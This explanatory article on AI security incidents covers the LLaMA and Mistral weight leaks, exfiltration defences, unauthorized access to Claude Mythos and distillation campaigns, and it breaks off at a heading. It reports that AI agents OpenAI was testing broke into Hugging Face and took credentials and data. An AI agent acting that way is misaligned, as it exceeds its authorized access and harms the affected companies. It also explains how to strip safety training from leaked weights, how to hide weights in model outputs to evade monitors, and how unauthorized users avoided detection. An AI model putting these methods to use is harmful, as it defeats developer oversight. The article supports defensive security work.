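# Leaked model weights, source code and internal documents: how AI security incidents differ

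## What an AI lab holds and what an outsider could do with each part

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, keep several things secret: the trained model, the code and methods that produced it, the software that turns it into a product, staff memos and messages, and whatever customers have typed in or uploaded. Reporters tend to call the loss of any of these an AI leak, which can make different incidents hard to tell apart from the headlines.

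In March 2023, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a user of the message board 4chan had posted a file through which anyone could download LLaMA, a language model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Anyone could then tamper with the model and deploy it as they wished (Fortune, 2023). *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes a leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. That leak did not expose the weights of Claude, the model on which the tool runs. A competitor could learn from the files how Anthropic had built its product, but would still need a model to make a copy work.

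Someone who mistakes a leak of source code for a leak of weights will wrongly believe that outsiders have a powerful model. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because they will think the company can patch the problem when the loss is permanent.

### What a lab makes on the way to a product

Work on a language model begins with training data, the text, images and other material from which the model learns. It is usually a very large collection of files that staff have gathered and cleaned. The American research organisation RAND (2024) repeated a rumour that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded 10 terabytes, about what ten good laptops hold. Developers often scrape this material from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators, so an outsider who stole it would mostly save the labour of collecting and cleaning it.

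Engineers then write training code, the software and settings that prepare the data and run the training. In later stages, this code also applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards higher scores. Engineers keep the code in repositories, shared stores that hold every version of every file. A complete pipeline built for one lab can run to tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

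That report is mainly about the ideas in the code, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. The term covers any technique or know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it is in code, a document or someone's memory. Some insights concern training, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. An insight may fill a whole codebase or fit into a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop pointed out that the core idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The stakes are considerable because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold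 gain each year.

Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. The weights are stored in a set of large files. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage estimates that a trillion weights take up a few terabytes; at two bytes per weight, the total is exactly two terabytes. The weights fit into an architecture, the structure that engineers choose before training, and a description of it is tiny by comparison. RAND singled out weights for protection because they combine everything that went into them, including, for GPT-4, a reported $78 million in training costs. Reproducing the weights would require the data, methods and computing power all over again.

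To offer the model to customers, the lab needs serving software, which loads the weights onto chips, passes each request through them and returns the answer. Like training code, it is mostly text, so it takes up only megabytes. An outsider could learn from it how to run large models faster or more cheaply. Open-source programs already do the basic job, so someone who has a model's weights can often run the model without the developer's software.

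Many products add agent code, also called a harness or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code's agent code ran to about 512,000 lines, by VentureBeat's count. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, is far shorter, usually a few pages of prose. A competitor can copy from both, and someone trying to get around a product's safeguards can study them for weak points.

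All this work also produces internal documents, such as memos, drafts, plans, chat messages and research notes not meant for publication. A leak of these may matter whether it contains one page or thousands. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that in 2026 a flaw in the app builder of SpaceXSI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, made some of the company's own material public, including an onboarding plan for staff, a sales map of 594 strategic accounts and eight advertising proposals. A rival salesperson could use these documents, but nobody could build a model from them.

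Once the product has users, the company also holds their conversations, uploaded files and account details. This data can take up more space than the model. 302.ai, which resells access to other companies' models, left 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) open to the public, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Images, video and audio took up nearly all of that space, but some 144,000 chat logs were more sensitive, as people had given their birth dates, home addresses and other personal details in them.

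Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems, and each is often just a line of characters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, and obtained internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After obtaining credentials, the agents moved into several internal server clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories among the things they reached.

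### Four questions about any leak

For each asset, we consider what the holder can do with it alone and what else the holder would need in hardware, data or skilled staff. We also consider whether the developer can undo the loss, and how long the asset gives its holder something that others cannot get openly.

Weights are nearly useful by themselves. According to RAND, the holder needs only two other things: the architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Running the model costs a small fraction of what training it does, though the holder must first find enough specialised chips to load files of this size. The holder can also change the model. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security's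 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that further training can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance intact. Their guidance is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same is true of a stolen copy.

An algorithmic insight can't be run like a model, so a group needs its own computing power, data and engineers to profit from it. Without these, it can at best sell the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless argue that some insights are worth more than any single model, because a lab can apply them to every later model it trains. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have used it to make each new model much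 more usable.

Brundage considers weights more important to protect than ideas. He argues that ideas are useful only with computing hardware, which governments can control to some degree, and only through better weights or better use of existing ones. He also thinks protecting a large fraction of a lab's ideas would cost too much, since a person can leave with them in their head, whereas almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to the weights to do their job. Much of this disagreement depends on who the thief is. A criminal group with a few rented servers gains far more from weights, while a rival lab with its own chips and staff may well prefer the recipe for making them.

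An outsider needs a model to run agent code, though not necessarily the one it was written for. They can use customer data for blackmail or fraud as soon as they read it, and they can use a credential until the system behind it stops accepting it.

Whether a loss can be undone depends partly on whether anyone made a copy. 302.ai took its files offline after the researchers got in touch, and Cybernews had no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them, though it could not rule that out. Copied credentials are the easiest to deal with, because the owner can cancel them and issue new ones, as Hugging Face did. This stops further use of the keys but does nothing about data the intruder has already taken. A developer cannot cancel copied weights in the same way. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. A developer that runs a closed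 model on its own systems can at least watch for misuse and shut accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic doing this with users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. The developer can do neither with a copy on someone else's hardware. Methods are also impossible to recall once someone has understood them.

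Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen technique stops giving an advantage when a better one replaces it or when someone else discovers it independently. They estimate that the advantage may last anything from weeks to years. Weights similarly lose their edge as developers release stronger models. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main line of development. Customer data ages differently because details such as a date of birth don't change. Stolen weights can remain dangerous after they stop giving their holder an advantage. A model that can help with a cyberattack this year will still be able to in five years, even if every attacker has something better by then.

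### How the assets get out

An accidental exposure happens without an attack, when someone sets the wrong permission on a storage folder, as apparently happened at 302.ai, or includes the wrong file in a release, which is how Anthropic explained the Claude Code leak. Insider theft is committed by someone the company let in. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is an allegation, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. In an outside intrusion, such as the one at Hugging Face, the intruder starts with no right of access. In a deliberate disclosure, the owner chooses to publish, as developers of open-weight models do, or an employee knowingly passes documents to a reporter or an official.

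Real cases can combine these. Meta deliberately released LLaMA to a limited group, and the model then spread more widely without Meta's consent. Insiders can also leak information unintentionally. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They also rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. These routes included exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former staff.

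State intelligence services are at the other extreme. RAND grades defences from one to five by how capable an attacker they can withstand. The Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below three, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify the report.

### Assets inside other assets

A lab's assets overlap. The same training method may exist in code, in a written guide and in the memory of the people who devised it, so a company that locks the repository has secured only one of the three. Anyone who obtains the weights can work out the architecture and perhaps some of the techniques behind it. Agent code may also contain insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolds and harnesses among the techniques worth protecting. Programmers sometimes leave passwords or keys in their code, so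 the first thing to check after a source-code leak is whether it contained any. Anthropic said that the Claude Code files contained none.

OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and staff with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Some research documentation was also available on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and in the chat program Slack, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which credits Reuters for the account. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects have separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one does not contain the weights. If so, an intruder who copied the whole shared repository would have learned a great deal about OpenAI's methods but would not have obtained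 the weights.

AI tools make scattered information easier to collect. Prosecutors say the engineer in the recorder case used an assistant meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' travel. One company's leak of customer data may also expose another company's research notes. Cybernews found that the documents 302.ai left open included some about the development of language models.

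## Leaked weights: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024

The two best-known leaks of model weights both began with a company giving copies to outsiders. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the French company Mistral gave a few early customers a model that reached the public in January 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best models that anyone can download only several months behind the best closed ones, so people looking for a capable model today have better options than either leaked one. LLaMA is still a good case for studying what happens after weights leak, because programmers recorded what they did with it almost day by day.

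### LLaMA: from approved researchers to everyone

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would judge applications for access case by case, including those from industrial laboratories, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta reasoned that few researchers had access to large models, so few could study why these models make things up or repeat prejudices.

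On Friday 3 March, a link to the files appeared on 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the files were soon available through several torrents, which let users download files from one another without a central server. Someone filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page asking the company to add a torrent link. Neither CyberScoop nor Vice identified the person who first passed the files on.

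Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its way of releasing models. It also tried to stop the spread. Vice described a notice in which Meta called one user's copy on GitHub a copyright infringement, and the copy then went offline. The head of Hugging Face warned its users not to upload the weights. Such notices can get a copy removed from a website, but a torrent has no single host to send them to.

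After the leak, Meta's licence restricted only the people who respected it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Stanford University had retrained LLaMA to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

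Some critics doubted that "leak" was the right word. In a June 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that his company should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and what had stopped any of them from sharing the files. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Whatever Meta intended, the senators were right to question the arrangement, because weights sent to many outsiders stay private only if every recipient keeps them private.

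### What people built on LLaMA in the following weeks

For about a week, few people could do much with the files, since models of this kind normally ran on data-centre chips. On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It uses quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, making the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8 GB.

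In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running two LLaMA models on his laptop within a day. Meta claimed that the larger of the two outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Willison estimated that running it would take several chips costing at least $8,000 each. On 12 March, another programmer got the smallest LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. A day later, someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. That was too slow for practical use, but by early May people were reportedly running language models on the same phone at five tokens per second. If the models were of similar size, that was a 130-fold improvement in under two months.

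The May figure comes from a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher argued that volunteers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. This was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it, but the memo's timeline of what others built is useful. Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March. A programmer then showed how to do similar retraining within hours on a single gaming graphics card. A group from several universities trained a better version, Vicuna, for $300, and the company Nomic trained GPT4All for $100. By the end of the month, another team had taught LLaMA to handle images with an hour of training.

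A chart in the memo, which Willison later reproduced, suggests how quickly quality rose. GPT-4 graded the answers of several models on a scale where ChatGPT scored 100. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 68, Alpaca scored 76 two weeks later, and Vicuna scored 92 a week after that, one point behind Google's chatbot, Bard. The memo called this grading method suspect, but human judgments pointed in a similar direction. In April, a group at Berkeley found that people preferred its model Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time.

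It is hard to say how much of this the leak caused. Meta had always meant to share LLaMA with groups like Stanford's, so Alpaca might well have appeared anyway. On 28 March, the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, so hobbyists no longer depended on LLaMA. The leak probably made the work happen sooner and opened it to many people Meta would never have approved. According to the memo, Meta was the clear winner because thousands of strangers were now improving its design for free.

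### Mistral: a customer's employee

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people linked it to Mistral because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". On one benchmark, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, so they are weak evidence of how good the model was.

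Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, so the company could quickly offer something to a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks where a copy came from. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer.

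He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files either. He left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the discussion that followed (Hugging Face, *Might consider attribution*), users thanked him, joked and asked for the original at full precision. Some had already converted the leaked copy back into the larger format, but one of them pointed out that this does not restore the precision lost in quantization. Another user reported running the model on a $30-a-month rented server without a graphics chip and getting answers to short prompts in under a minute.

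Mistral probably had little reason to worry, as Mensch called the model old and said the company had made good progress since. But the outcome was much the same as for Meta, because people outside the company had the files and kept using them whether or not it objected.

### What the weights let their holder do

Anyone who has the weights can use the model without an account, and the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. Willison described the companies' control over how people used their models as "a thin layer of defence", which disappeared once the model ran on his laptop. Blumenthal and Hawley pointed out that if people find a new way to misuse a closed model, the developer can update it for everyone at once, but cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

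The senators illustrated this with a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. Meta had released LLaMA without training it to refuse such requests, or even to follow instructions, so nobody had to remove any safeguards to get the note.

Developers have since added such training to most models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of experiments and concludes that the training's effect is shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. In another, researchers removed protections from a closed model through the retraining service that its developer offered to customers. A developer that keeps its weights secret but offers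 such a service therefore still faces this risk, though it can change or withdraw the service.

Researchers want to build models that resist such tampering, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that retraining has less to restore. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, nobody yet knows which capabilities this works for, or how to estimate the worst that a determined person could make a given model do. A developer whose weights leak today should therefore assume that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

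Someone with the weights can also trace the calculations behind the model's answers and change parts of it to see what happens, while other users see only the answers. Meta said it shared LLaMA to allow this kind of study, and the senators accepted that outside study can expose flaws that others then fix. Having the weights also lets someone looking for weak points test the model as often as they like without the developer noticing.

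The last advantage is that every copy is as good as the first, which in some ways makes the other advantages permanent. People who retrained LLaMA could often publish a small file containing only their changes, rather than the whole model, and anyone with the original could apply them. According to the Google memo, these files were independent of Meta's licence.

There is little evidence from LLaMA's first months of how much harm the leak did. CyberScoop thought ordinary users could easily use the model for spam and disinformation, but would need a fair amount of skill to use it for more specialised harmful work. The misuse the senators cited by June was mild. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators' other example was Stanford's public demonstration of Alpaca, which the university took down after it gave false and troubling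 answers. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models had done far more good than harm and expected the same of LLaMA. In 2024, a US government review, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to develop the means to monitor them and to act if they became more capable.

This offers some reassurance about models of that generation but little evidence about stronger ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote at the time of the leak that nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so each one that spreads widely is another chance for somebody to find a truly dangerous ability in it. LLaMA turned out to be harmless, or nearly so. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems would be dangerous, and nobody would be monitoring the person who had it.

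### What the holder still lacks

Hardware is the main obstacle, and the amount needed can be estimated from the size of the file. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1,000 GB. The specialised chips that run such models, usually called accelerators, often have 80 GB of memory each, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. The conversations that the model is handling take up additional memory. Thirteen accelerators would cost more than $100,000 at the minimum price that Willison gave in 2023, not counting the servers around them.

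At 1 MB per second, a 1 TB file takes about 11.6 days to transfer, while a 60 MB code file takes one minute. The table compares several sizes, with quantized versions at half a byte per parameter.

| File | Size | Time to move at 1 MB per second | 80 GB accelerators needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code file | 60 MB | 1 minute | none |
| LLaMA 7B, quantized | 4 GB | 67 minutes | 1, or a laptop |
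| LLaMA 65B, two bytes per parameter | 130 GB | 1.5 days | 2 |
| One trillion parameters, quantized | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 7 |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 13 |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 23.1 days | 25 |

LLaMA was unusually easy to use once leaked because hobbyists could download its smaller versions in an evening and run them at home. A large modern model would suit a company, a state or a criminal group that could afford to buy or rent the accelerators needed to run it.

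Software was not a major obstacle for LLaMA because Meta had published the code and Gerganov could work from a description of the design. A closed model's design may be unpublished, which makes this step harder. Finally, a leak includes only the model as it was on one day. The holder doesn't get the developer's later versions and corrections, or the search tools and other services that customers use with the model. How fast the stolen copy loses its value depends on the same factors that make a stolen method outdated, which the Google trade-secret case shows more clearly.

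### Size as a defence

The transfer times above assume a slow connection. At 1 GB per second, which data centres easily handle, a thief could copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes. Size therefore protects a model only if the developer restricts how much data can leave the servers that hold it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, credit Greenblatt with a 2024 proposal to limit uploads from those servers to what customers need.

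Customers need very little data if the model produces only text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 KB, so a million users would receive 30 GB a day. Even if an intruder could replace every answer with a piece of the model, extracting a one-terabyte model would take more than a month, and customers would notice long before then. The limit has to be looser if the model also produces images, speech or video, because the developer must let far more data through.

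A careful intruder would hide pieces of the model in normal-looking answers. Filters that search for long strings of numbers or strange wording would miss them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a check for whether the model really produced the answer.

Their method relies on how language models produce each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random, using a starting number called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer, although tiny rounding differences between chips sometimes change which token is picked. An intruder who hides a message in the answer has to choose some tokens that this process would not have produced.

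In the proposed system, a separate, better-protected server recalculates the first server's answers. It estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest run, allowing for rounding, and flags those that are too unlikely. This takes less computation than generating the answers did, because the second server already has the full text and can process it all at once. The intruder can then hide information only in the few places where rounding could explain more than one choice of token.

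Rinberg and colleagues tried the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left an intruder less than 0.5% of the original capacity for smuggling data, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model from a system that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate of less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A service that handles millions of answers would have to investigate very different numbers of them at the two rates.

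The aim is to slow the theft. An intruder who copies pieces of a model from thousands of servers at once may finish before anyone can react. If the theft takes weeks, the developer's security staff have a chance to find and remove the intruder, and if it takes most of a year, the model may be out of date when the last piece arrives. Rinberg and colleagues present their check as one part of a larger system, since an intruder may also steal a backup or get into the machines staff use to develop the model. Brown and colleagues found that thieves could compress weights much further than developers normally do, which weakens the protection that a model's size gives.

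Other defences protect weights in hardware or help trace stolen copies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. The leaders' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Confidential computing, which processes weights and other secrets inside a protected part of the hardware, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module built to hold weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though the ranking came from the leaders they consulted. Brown and colleagues favour watermarks, which they consider cheap and effective for tracing a stolen copy.

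A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented either the LLaMA or the Mistral leak, because both companies had sent the files out on purpose. A watermark may help identify a customer who breaks an agreement, and the risk of being identified may deter some people, but Mistral's case showed that it does not bring the file back. A company that wants to keep a model closed can protect it more reliably by letting partners use it without giving them the weights. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered doing this.

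### The record of theft from closed labs

Meta was already distributing LLaMA when it leaked, and the leaked Mistral model was an old one that the company had built on Meta's published work, so neither case amounts to the theft of a leading closed model.

In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the company behind Grok about the danger of such a theft. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of how they guard against it. He wrote that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity. Alper covered the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées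 dans l'IA* and noted that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation, in which Chinese companies trained models on the answers of American ones, but this does not require the weights. None of the companies had responded to Reuters' request for comment when the article appeared.

The few known cases don't show how many thefts have taken place. An intelligence service that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a company might not have noticed the theft or might prefer not to announce it. Khanna was asking for information that only the companies could provide.

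A later incident came closer to a loss of weights. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the attackers in the first breach gained access in some cases to customers' datasets and "partially created" AI models. Access does not prove that they copied the models, and a customer's unfinished model is not comparable to a frontier lab's best work. Greig's (2026) *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, which draws on the company's 9 November notice, lists billing records, credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data" but does not mention weights.

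## Capability taken without the weights: unauthorized use of Claude Mythos, and distillation

Outsiders can get much of the value of a closed model without obtaining its weights. They can use the model without permission or train another model on its answers. American developers faced both in 2026.

### A private forum gets into Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 companies and other institutions access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release this version to the public because attackers could use it to find the same flaws. A group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorized access to Mythos the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026).

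The public learned of this two weeks later from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group did it. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic kept the model, based on information about the company's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training firm.

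Anthropic confirmed much less. *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, from CBS News, reports that the company was looking into a report of unauthorized access through one of the outside vendors that help it develop models. Anthropic said it had so far found no breach beyond the vendor's systems and no sign that its own had been compromised. Later in April, the trade site VKTR wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. No findings from the investigation appear to have become public since.

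No report claims that the users copied the weights, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article said they had "leaked" the model. They sent prompts to Mythos and received its answers, as paying customers do with other models. Anthropic could therefore log what they did, and the group seems to have known this. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice and shut them out.

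A developer can also withdraw a hosted model altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled some access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government issued an export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). But the ability to cut off access is of little use until the developer notices the unauthorized users, and the Discord group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

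A malicious group could have done a lot of harm in those two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. An attacker with the same tool could look for flaws in programs whose makers had not yet checked them, and would still know about those flaws after losing access. Fortune (2026) warned that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may not be able to keep up.

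David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to let an outsider in. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing, since the forum's success shows only that access was easy to get. He was unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was real and how much was marketing.

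### How distillation works

Someone with access to a model can also save its answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. Developers worldwide use it for legitimate purposes, such as giving a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is called the student.

To distill a model, a developer sends the teacher many tasks in the areas the developer cares about, such as programming or mathematics. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get that too, and throws out the poor ones. It then trains the student on the remaining examples, adjusting the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did. The student is normally a model that has already learned language from a large body of text.

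Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation that describes a small case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used a second OpenAI model to translate and process these into 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them.

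The defences that slow the theft of weights don't help here. At roughly four bytes per token, a billion tokens of answers take up 4 GB, less than a hundredth of the size of even a quantized trillion-parameter model. A check for tampered answers wouldn't help either, because the person collecting answers wants the model's normal output.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's answers its makers can obtain and how much computing power they have for training. "Adversarial" here means that the student's makers don't have permission from the teacher's owner. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to develop rival models.

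### The American advisory of September 2026

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

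In the advisory, the agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also accuse MiniMax of using Anthropic's Claude Code for its own programming and trying to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company's data would have cost.

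For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the models and skills involved but not the account records that would let an outsider check the claims. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Yet they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates as printed can't all be right.

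Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a September report in which Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. OpenAI found that more than 4,000 users had made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning in July. It said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of this campaign, but it was not sure that everyone involved was working together.

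A developer therefore has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are connected. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs, including accounts that are busy day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. The companies make detection harder by going through resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The agencies suggest that developers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, or secretly send those users' requests to a weaker model. Honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and not know why.

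In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* carried a report by The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's newest model. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

Chinese officials had discussed distillation with American officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called it an ordinary technique and said it was willing to act against proven theft, according to Mediafax. China later warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also defended distillation, calling it an important principle of open-source development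 and arguing that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

### Hidden reasoning and Xint's finding

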